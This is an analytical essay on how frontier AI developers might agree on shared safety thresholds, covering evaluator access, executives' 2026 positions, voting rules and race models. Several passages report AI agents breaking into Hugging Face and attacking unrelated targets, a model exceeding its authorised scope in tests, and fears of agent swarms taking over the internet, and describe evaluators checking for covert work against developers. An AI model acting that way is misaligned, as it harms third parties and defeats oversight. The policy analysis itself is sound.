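Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek showed in *Optimal Delegation* (2008) that the party in charge should allow one unbroken range of choices, as a cap does, when its preferences are close enough to the member's. Otherwise it may be better to remove options from the middle of the range, so that the member has to choose between clearly different ones.

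Several of the example's assumptions are doubtful for AI. It assumes that the member knows the right threshold exactly, but real developers are often unsure what their models can do, which makes their discretion less valuable. It also assumes that the group knows how biased the member is and agrees on what the right threshold would be, although members who differ in how much they worry about catastrophe may disagree. In the example, each member's choice affects only its own result, so no member loosens its threshold because a rival has, and there are no penalties or rewards.

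The penalty is also the same for being too lax as for being too strict, although a catastrophe is worse than a delayed product. If the penalty for being too lax is four times as large, the best cap for a bias of 2 falls from 8 to 6. The exact numbers therefore matter much less than the directions in which they move.

In practice, the most troublesome assumption is that the group can see which threshold a member has actually used. A member bound by a cap of 8 could write down 8 as its threshold, then judge that a model at 9 has not reached it. If the group sets a shared threshold but lets each member decide whether a model has reached it, the cap may constrain members very little.

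### How companies make determinations

The evidence about a model near a threshold is usually mixed, so much depends on what a company does when it is unsure. OpenAI took precautions when it was unsure about ChatGPT agent, and did so again when it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. Anthropic also had doubts about Claude Opus 4.6, but it determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research.

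How likely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before a company acts depends on how bad the company thinks each possible mistake would be. If it thinks missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, it should act as if the model has crossed the threshold whenever the chance is above 10%. A company that thinks the two mistakes equally bad would wait until the chance was above 50%. If both used the same written threshold and test, and both estimated a 30% chance, the first would restrict its model and the second would not. A group could prevent this by agreeing on a default, for example that a model counts as having crossed the threshold unless its developer can show otherwise.

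Outsiders can now sometimes see enough to reach their own view. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate lies inside that interval, so the estimate could not show by itself whether the threshold had been reached.

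METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought the report and Anthropic's policy showed that the company had already crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz records in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. The determination became formal only when Anthropic itself announced it a few days later.

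ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, but that Anthropic "redacted a lot". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help other developers accelerate too.

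### What embedded evaluators can do

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI, but the two companies have carried it out quite differently.

Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its models in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

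METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three access levels, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make all its safety information public, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

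OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second assessment is still under discussion |
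| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators get source code, training data, monitoring records and intermediate versions of models where their work requires it. METR can decide what to look for within its agreed training run and design its own experiments. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical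 difficulty.

Apollo's access to people is more restricted. It may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots and that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

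Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each team's members and has the final say on much of what they investigate. OpenAI had also stated its preferences beforehand. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication.

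Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders choose some of the tests and do much of the checking, but they keep the power to set thresholds, make formal determinations and choose safeguards. Anthropic has gone further by letting METR examine its safety practices generally and publicly dispute a determination. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A second assessment by Transluce may come closer to covering this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry it out over about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

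More access would also require more people to use it. METR and another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reports that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that assessors often design their studies differently because they lack common technical standards.

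## What it means for members to differ about catastrophic risk

Two developers can read the same evaluators' report and still disagree about whether to release a model, for any of four reasons. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. One may give extra weight to very large losses. One may expect to bear more of the damage. Or one may have more to gain from the release. Only the extra weight on large losses is a risk attitude in the strict sense, because it would remain if both developers agreed on the probability and size of the harm.

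### One release, four reasons to disagree

Suppose two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, each have a model that would earn $10 billion if released. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion. Alder thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing its model would cause one, an expected loss of $100 billion, so it holds back. Birch puts the chance for its own model at 0.05%, an expected loss of $5 billion, so it releases. Both weigh harm in the same way and differ only in how likely they think a catastrophe is.

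If each company counts only its own loss, say $100 billion in compensation, lost customers and lost market value, Alder's expected loss falls to $1 billion and Birch's to $50 million, and both release. Alder still believes its release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but other people would bear 99% of the loss.

Birch might instead count society's whole loss and weight catastrophic losses at three times their dollar cost, perhaps because society could not recover from them. The expected loss then counts as $15 billion, and Birch holds back even though its probability estimate is the same.

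A developer's commercial position can also reverse its decision. If a rival already sold a similar model, Birch might earn only $3 billion from its release, less than its expected loss of $5 billion, so it would not release. If Alder stood to earn $150 billion, it would release despite its 1% estimate.

| Developer | Gain from release | Chance of catastrophe | Loss it counts | Weight on the loss | Weighted expected loss | Decision |
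|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $10 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 1 | $100 billion | Hold back |
| Birch | $10 billion | 0.05% | $10 trillion | 1 | $5 billion | Release |
| Alder, own loss only | $10 billion | 1% | $100 billion | 1 | $1 billion | Release |
| Birch, own loss only | $10 billion | 0.05% | $100 billion | 1 | $0.05 billion | Release |
| Birch, averse to large losses | $10 billion | 0.05% | $10 trillion | 3 | $15 billion | Hold back |
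| Birch, with less to gain | $3 billion | 0.05% | $10 trillion | 1 | $5 billion | Hold back |
| Alder, with more to gain | $150 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 1 | $100 billion | Release |

In general, a developer holds back when

*p* × *w* × *s* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *w* the extra weight on large losses, *s* the share of the damage that the developer counts, *L* the cost to society and *G* the gain from release. An outsider who sees only the decision learns which side is larger but cannot tell why.

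A group that wants its members to agree needs to know why they disagree, because each cause has a different remedy. Shared evidence can help when members disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. If joint tests convinced Birch that the chance was 0.2%, its expected loss would rise to $20 billion and it would hold back. But evidence would not help if both companies counted only their own losses, because Birch could accept Alder's estimate of 1% and still release.

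Liability makes a company take more of the damage into account, but no company can pay out more than it is worth. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI* gives Anthropic's value in its last private funding round as $965 billion. If a company of that size expected a catastrophe to cost it everything, its expected loss at Alder's 1% would be $9.65 billion, so it would still release a model that earned $10 billion. Liability also depends on courts being able to collect damages, and they might not be able to after the worst disasters.

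Bargaining can change what members gain or lose by waiting, since a company may lose much less from a delay if its competitors delay too. Members also have to bargain over how much weight to give large losses, unless a government sets it, because no experiment can show whether those losses should be multiplied by one or by three.

### What the executives said in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his case for slowing down mainly on probability and time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally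 misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about loss of control. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In the example, a delay that cut Alder's estimate from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $50 billion to society, but $500 million to a company that counted only its own $100 billion loss.

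Amodei proposes three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first alone. Amodei asked for government help with the second, including an antitrust waiver. He wants companies to take the time they need to make models safe, not to stop training them. Three days later, he told a Salesforce conference that businesses were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that AI could already provide (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If he is right, customers would lose less from a delay than the excitement over each new model suggests.

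Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as writing a day later that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. He also regards some accidents as unavoidable. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he told the Salesforce conference he hoped the industry could learn quickly from accidents and perhaps avoid the catastrophic ones, though this works only if the small accidents come first.

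Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace when he backed Amodei in September, but he was no longer in charge of Google's frontier models from day to day. He had been chief executive of Google DeepMind when he proposed a standards body in July. On 5 August Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that he would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee DeepMind's operations, including the development of its Gemini models.

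Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But he is wary of large rivals using a joint supervisory body to take the lead on the industry's rules, according to 정 (2026), *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, a Korean report that draws on the Financial Times. He prefers mutual inspection. Under his proposal, described in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*, developers, including Chinese ones, would have a week or two to examine one another's models before release and report dangers to Washington and Beijing. He repeated the idea in September, and StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* notes that xAI's rivals had not agreed. The plan would avoid giving power to a central body, but it would also give xAI an early look at its competitors' work.

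Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown on 15 September. He argued that each company already has enough reason to slow down when its own models need it, because customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies face "significant" liability if their models cause harm (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He called outside evaluators "industry best practice" and said he wanted more of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also said that Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, and that other companies could do the same. But he reportedly advised President Trump against the industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

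Zuckerberg's argument is about how much of the loss a company bears. It is convincing for harms to customers, such as an agent deleting their files, but much weaker for harms to everyone else, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will be satisfied with a model that provides it. Liability would have to make the company bear those other losses, and it can fall short for the reason the example gives. Zuckerberg gave no estimate of the chance of catastrophe in these remarks, so he may be as worried about the danger as Amodei but more confident in the incentives.

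Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputes the danger more directly, calling the recent warnings and predictions irresponsible. He thinks a company that notices a safety problem should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". That rule depends on the company noticing the problem in time, which Amodei doubts will happen.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to a few companies writing the rules, but he shares some of the concern about risk. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. He supports his objection with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating firms for its capital rules and never published how another firm could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they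 later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The comparison is a good argument for open entry and for evaluators whom developers do not pay, but it does not show that thresholds should be lax.

Gomez wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). He may also disagree with Amodei about the most extreme outcomes, since *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he challenged doomsday predictions at a conference. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a position between the two. He supported independent auditors and mechanisms for pacing, but said that a handful of companies must not control the frontier.

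### Disagreement inside the companies

Employees do not always share their chief executive's views on risk. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Three senior people at Meta also signed: Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research; and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk.

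The letter asks only for "the option to buy time", so someone who thought a slowdown unnecessary for now could have signed it. The Meta signatories may have agreed with Zuckerberg about what Meta should do in September, but they wanted tools for slowing the whole industry, while he argued that each company could manage its own pace. The letter says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Staff chose whether to sign, and the letter does not give the number who could have, so it cannot show how common these views are in any company.

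A second sign of disagreement at Meta came on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to act very differently from its "default path". That is closer to Amodei's language than to the view that competition and liability are enough.

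Wang defended Meta the next day in a follow-up post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He cited the company's delay of its Muse agent, its leading part in the "SI Accords" that he said all its peers had signed, and Zuckerberg's call to spend most computing power on customers. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that Wang did not say in his original essay whether Meta is on the default path. The quoted passages also do not call for a common threshold. They show that one of Meta's most senior executives fears losing control of AI, but a group trying to agree on a limit would still need to ask Meta whether that fear changes what it is prepared to sign.

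### How far to trust the statements

Each side can explain the other's views by its business interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned that large developers could use safety to obtain rules that favour them. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes the call for more time but suspects it is an attempt to head off government regulation. 정 reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending roughly doubled to $2.22 million.

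A large developer's support for safety rules could plausibly be self-interested, but that depends on the rule. Large developers can afford expensive audits more easily than small ones, so compulsory audits may protect them. A shared limit on capability works against the leading developer, because it stops the leader first and lets others catch up. Anthropic's support for such a limit would therefore be better evidence of real concern than its support for accrediting auditors. Amodei has asked for both standards and limits on the rate of progress, but the planned Standards Authority has so far concentrated on standards and evaluation.

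OpenAI's support for a law is also some evidence. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require frontier developers to accept outside evaluators. The law would make it harder for OpenAI to withdraw its own promise. But its main rivals would face the same requirement, so the bill may do little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position.

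The opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Meta is building an open ecosystem of models and tools for other developers, and 정 notes a concern that rules set in advance would favour large companies with closed models. Nvidia sells more chips when companies train more models and build more data centres, and Meta is one of its big customers. Meta can reply that it already uses outside evaluators and accepts that it should pay for the harm it causes. Gomez can say that government rules would bind Cohere as well.

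Self-interest doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe a company's position on a slowdown, because it could explain either support or opposition. If Anthropic supports a slowdown, critics can say that it is protecting its lead, and if xAI supports one, they can say that it wants time to catch up. A selfish motive also doesn't make an argument wrong. Alberto similarly takes Amodei's worries at face value in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, because a reader can look for weaknesses in the proposal without first deciding whether Amodei means it.

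A stated view is better evidence of what someone believes if they held it before it became profitable. Musk wrote in 2023 that AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, was a "significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons", and he signed that year's open letter calling for a pause. His stated belief seems fairly stable. Yet he has become a major investor in AI, and International Business Times puts SpaceX's four largest deals to supply AI computing power at about $45.7 billion in annual revenue. His statements don't show whether he expects his companies to make the outcome safer, thinks his own restraint would change little, or finds that the gains outweigh his worry.

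Stated probabilities also need careful interpretation. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. Someone can believe this and still work for a company that keeps releasing frontier models, because the figure covers the whole technology over ten years, while a release decision depends on how much risk one model adds. If 100 releases contributed equally to a 10% risk, each would add about 0.1%. At that level, a release that earns $10 billion would break even against a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, though human extinction would be far worse than that. Amodei also argues that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Someone who accepts this may think that a careful company lowers the total risk by continuing, however high that risk is.

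### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Companies give better evidence of their attitudes to risk when they give something up. By mid-September, the supporters of pacing had shown little sign of doing so. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that none had named a forthcoming model it would delay as part of Amodei's initiative, or said how long a slowdown should last. Anthropic released two new models and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in the days before Amodei's essay.

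But both companies had already interrupted some of their work. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing the model to a limited set of users. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Meta, which most firmly rejected a common slowdown, also claims one of the longest delays, and it did not ask its rivals to wait. It said it had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that delay was for safety and how much was the ordinary work of finishing a product.

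A short pause is also weak evidence of whether a company cares about harm to society. If a model would earn $10 billion evenly over a year, delaying it by two weeks costs about $385 million. A company that would itself lose $100 billion in a catastrophe would still benefit from the delay if it lowered the chance of one by 0.4 percentage points. OpenAI could have thought a pause worthwhile for purely private reasons after its agents broke into another company.

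In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another incident. Then, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Shelving a model that customers are waiting for probably costs much more than a fortnight's delay. But customers may also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions, so Zuckerberg could fairly cite the decision as an example of market incentives working. OpenAI still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra that October.

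Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety, while Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Companies postpone listings for many reasons, so this difference is weak evidence about either company's attitude to catastrophe.

A company would reveal more by holding back a model that worked as its customers wanted and mainly endangered other people. OpenAI's decision in November to offer GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers comes close, because most victims of its misuse would never have bought it. But OpenAI also had its own losses to consider. California sued the company that month, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards, and Asianet Newsable reports that the suit cited the attack on Hugging Face.

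## How a group turns different preferences into one threshold

When members want different thresholds, the group may adopt a strict one, a lax one or none, depending on how members vote, who can leave, and what kind of harm they are trying to prevent.

### Five members and one vote

Suppose five developers would add safeguards when a model reaches capability levels 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 respectively, where a higher number is a laxer threshold. They want a shared minimum standard, which each may exceed. Suppose for now that a member votes for a rule only if it is no stricter than the member's own threshold. A rule at 9 then gets five votes, a rule at 7 gets four, and so on.

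| Votes needed | Strictest rule that can pass | Members that must change | Laxest member afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five (unanimity) | 9 | None | 9 |
| Four | 7 | One | 7 |
| Three (majority) | 5 | Two | 5 |
| Two | 3 | Three | 3 |
| One (the strictest member decides) | 2 | Four | 2 |

Requiring unanimity produces a rule that all five members can sign but that changes nothing. A majority vote produces the median, 5, which binds the members who want 7 and 9. Members also gain nothing by exaggerating under the median. If the member who wants 9 claimed to want 20, the median would still be 5, whereas the average would rise from 5.2 to 7.4.

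Members can also leave. If the two laxest leave after the majority vote, the rule at 5 no longer constrains anyone, because the other three already act at 5 or earlier. The laxest active developer, now outside the group, still acts only at 9. If the remaining three vote again, they set the rule at 3, which gives the member at 5 a reason to leave too.

Accounts of the planned Standards Authority, including 李's, which is the fullest, do not say which of these rules the Authority would use. If each of the three founders had a veto, the laxest would set the threshold, while under majority voting two could impose a threshold on the third. The Frontier Model Forum mostly writes up what its members already agree on, which has much the same effect as requiring unanimity.

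### Why a lax member might accept a stricter rule

The example assumes that a company wants the same threshold for the group as it would choose alone. The company may want a different one, because the group's threshold also binds its rivals.

Suppose the member at 9 would lose $4 billion by moving to level 5 alone, mostly because customers would leave for the member at 7. The move would also make an industry-wide disaster slightly less likely, which is worth $0.5 billion to the company. It would be $3.5 billion worse off overall, so it stays at 9. If the member at 7 also had to move to 5, customers would have no laxer developer to switch to. The cost might then fall to $1 billion, and the benefit might rise to $2 billion because both of the laxest developers would be more careful. The company would gain $1 billion overall and could sensibly vote for 5, so even a group that requires unanimity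 might adopt a threshold that changes what its members do.

A developer may therefore sign a stricter rule than the one in its own framework. But this argument does not hold for a member that sees no benefit in lower risk, and it is weaker if a large developer such as DeepSeek stays outside the group and takes the members' customers. The member whose own threshold is 9 would also do even better if it secretly went back to 9 while everyone else kept to 5.

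### When the laxest developer determines the risk

A single lax developer matters more for some harms than for others. It matters most for weakest-link risks, where everyone's risk depends mainly on the least careful developer. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land, so the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

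Pandemic weapons fit this description fairly well. If one company publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a contagious pathogen, refusals by every other company's models do little to protect the public. A model that escapes its developer's control and spreads across the internet fits too, since one escape may be enough to cause the harm.

Harm to a developer's own customers depends on how many people use its product. If agents delete their users' files, for example, each company that becomes more careful prevents some of the damage, even if the others do not. Every lax model also adds to the total amount of fraud, but criminals can switch to the laxest one available, so restraint by the other developers prevents less fraud than their market share would suggest.

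With some safety work, by contrast, everyone benefits from the single best effort. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in models, it can publish the method for the rest to use. A group can benefit from this without unanimity, or even many members.

For weakest-link harms, a group should judge a voting rule mainly by the threshold the laxest developer ends up using, even if that developer has left the group. A majority vote that drives out the members who prefer 7 and 9 achieves nothing, because the laxest developer still uses 9. A four-fifths vote that keeps everyone at 7 or below is therefore better.

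### The unilateralist's curse

Developers that agree completely about how much risk to accept can still release too many dangerous models, because one developer's mistake is enough for a dangerous model to be released. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five developers could each release a certain kind of model, which is in fact dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

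1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 0.41

or 41%. With ten developers it would be 65%.

In Bostrom and colleagues' full model, each agent's estimate of an action's value to society is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so about 58% of the time. No agent is selfish or biased towards action, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

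Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors overlap. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release in the example would be only 10%. The real chance is probably between 10% and 41%, and it is higher when companies judge their models by different methods.

A vote on each model would help. Suppose each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

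| Votes needed for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If every member has a veto, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group blocks many models it should allow. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the other four think would do good.

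The best voting rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, a majority vote does best when releasing a dangerous model is less than 9 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring four votes does best from 9 to 729 times, and giving every member a veto does best above that. Members with different attitudes to catastrophe may therefore disagree about the voting rule before they disagree about any model.

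Companies can reduce the problem without a vote if each allows for the chance that it alone judges a model safe. In the example, if half of such models are dangerous, a developer that judges a model safe but learns that the other four judged it dangerous should put the probability of danger at 99.9%. A company that does not know the others' views can require a safety margin that grows with the number of companies. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this margin for a case where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above 0, each of two agents if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four if its estimate is above 1.

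They recognise that people rarely reason this well, so they also suggest that agents act on the group's decision even when they still disagree with it. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. The microbiologists had to agree on a temporary halt to one kind of experiment, which is simpler than agreeing on a permanent threshold for products that earn billions of dollars.

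Any vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a member that intends to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence the others without accepting the same constraint. They also point out that a vote limited to those able to act can be skewed, because anyone who thought the project a bad idea may never have developed the ability. A standards body made up of frontier developers has this problem, because organisations that consider frontier AI too dangerous to build would have no vote.

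*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting against their peers' wishes. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from slightly more unilateral action. This reply is somewhat convincing for AI releases, since developers already have strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It is much less convincing as a reason for employees to keep quiet about safety problems.

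### A race in which safety costs speed

The curse involves honest mistakes, but competition can make companies less careful even when they know the risk exactly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

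A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. Against this, it adds the same tiny amount of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

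*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike one another more. They take more when *μ* is high, because a team then gains little by cutting corners compared with what it gains from being good at building AI.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

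| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The exact percentages mean little, because nobody can measure enmity or *μ* for real companies. Surprisingly, information can make teams less safe. A team that knows its lead is small has to skimp on safety to keep it, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to. Several proposals for shared thresholds require developers to publish comparable test results or perplexity scores, which would also show rivals how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Their other results have exceptions too. For example, extra teams make a disaster less likely when *μ* is high and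 each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a capable team that has no need to take risks.

This model has one race and one prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It therefore leaves out the danger from a careless developer in fourth place. Real companies also release a series of AI systems and can change course between releases.

The model gives every team the same enmity and the same view of disaster, but its logic extends to two teams that differ. Suppose both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can win only if its safety level is at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) by losing and *s* − 0.2 by just winning. With an enmity of 0.5, the two payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.4, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without making it worthwhile for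 the follower to overtake.

Suppose the follower fears disaster more, and values it at −1 instead of 0. By the same comparison, the leader can then raise its safety level to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If the follower instead had the original values but thought every risk of disaster was a tenth smaller than it really is, the leader would have to lower its safety level to about 0.29. The leader's own fear of disaster doesn't change any of these figures, because however worried it is, it would rather win at the highest safety level it can than let the follower win at a lower one.

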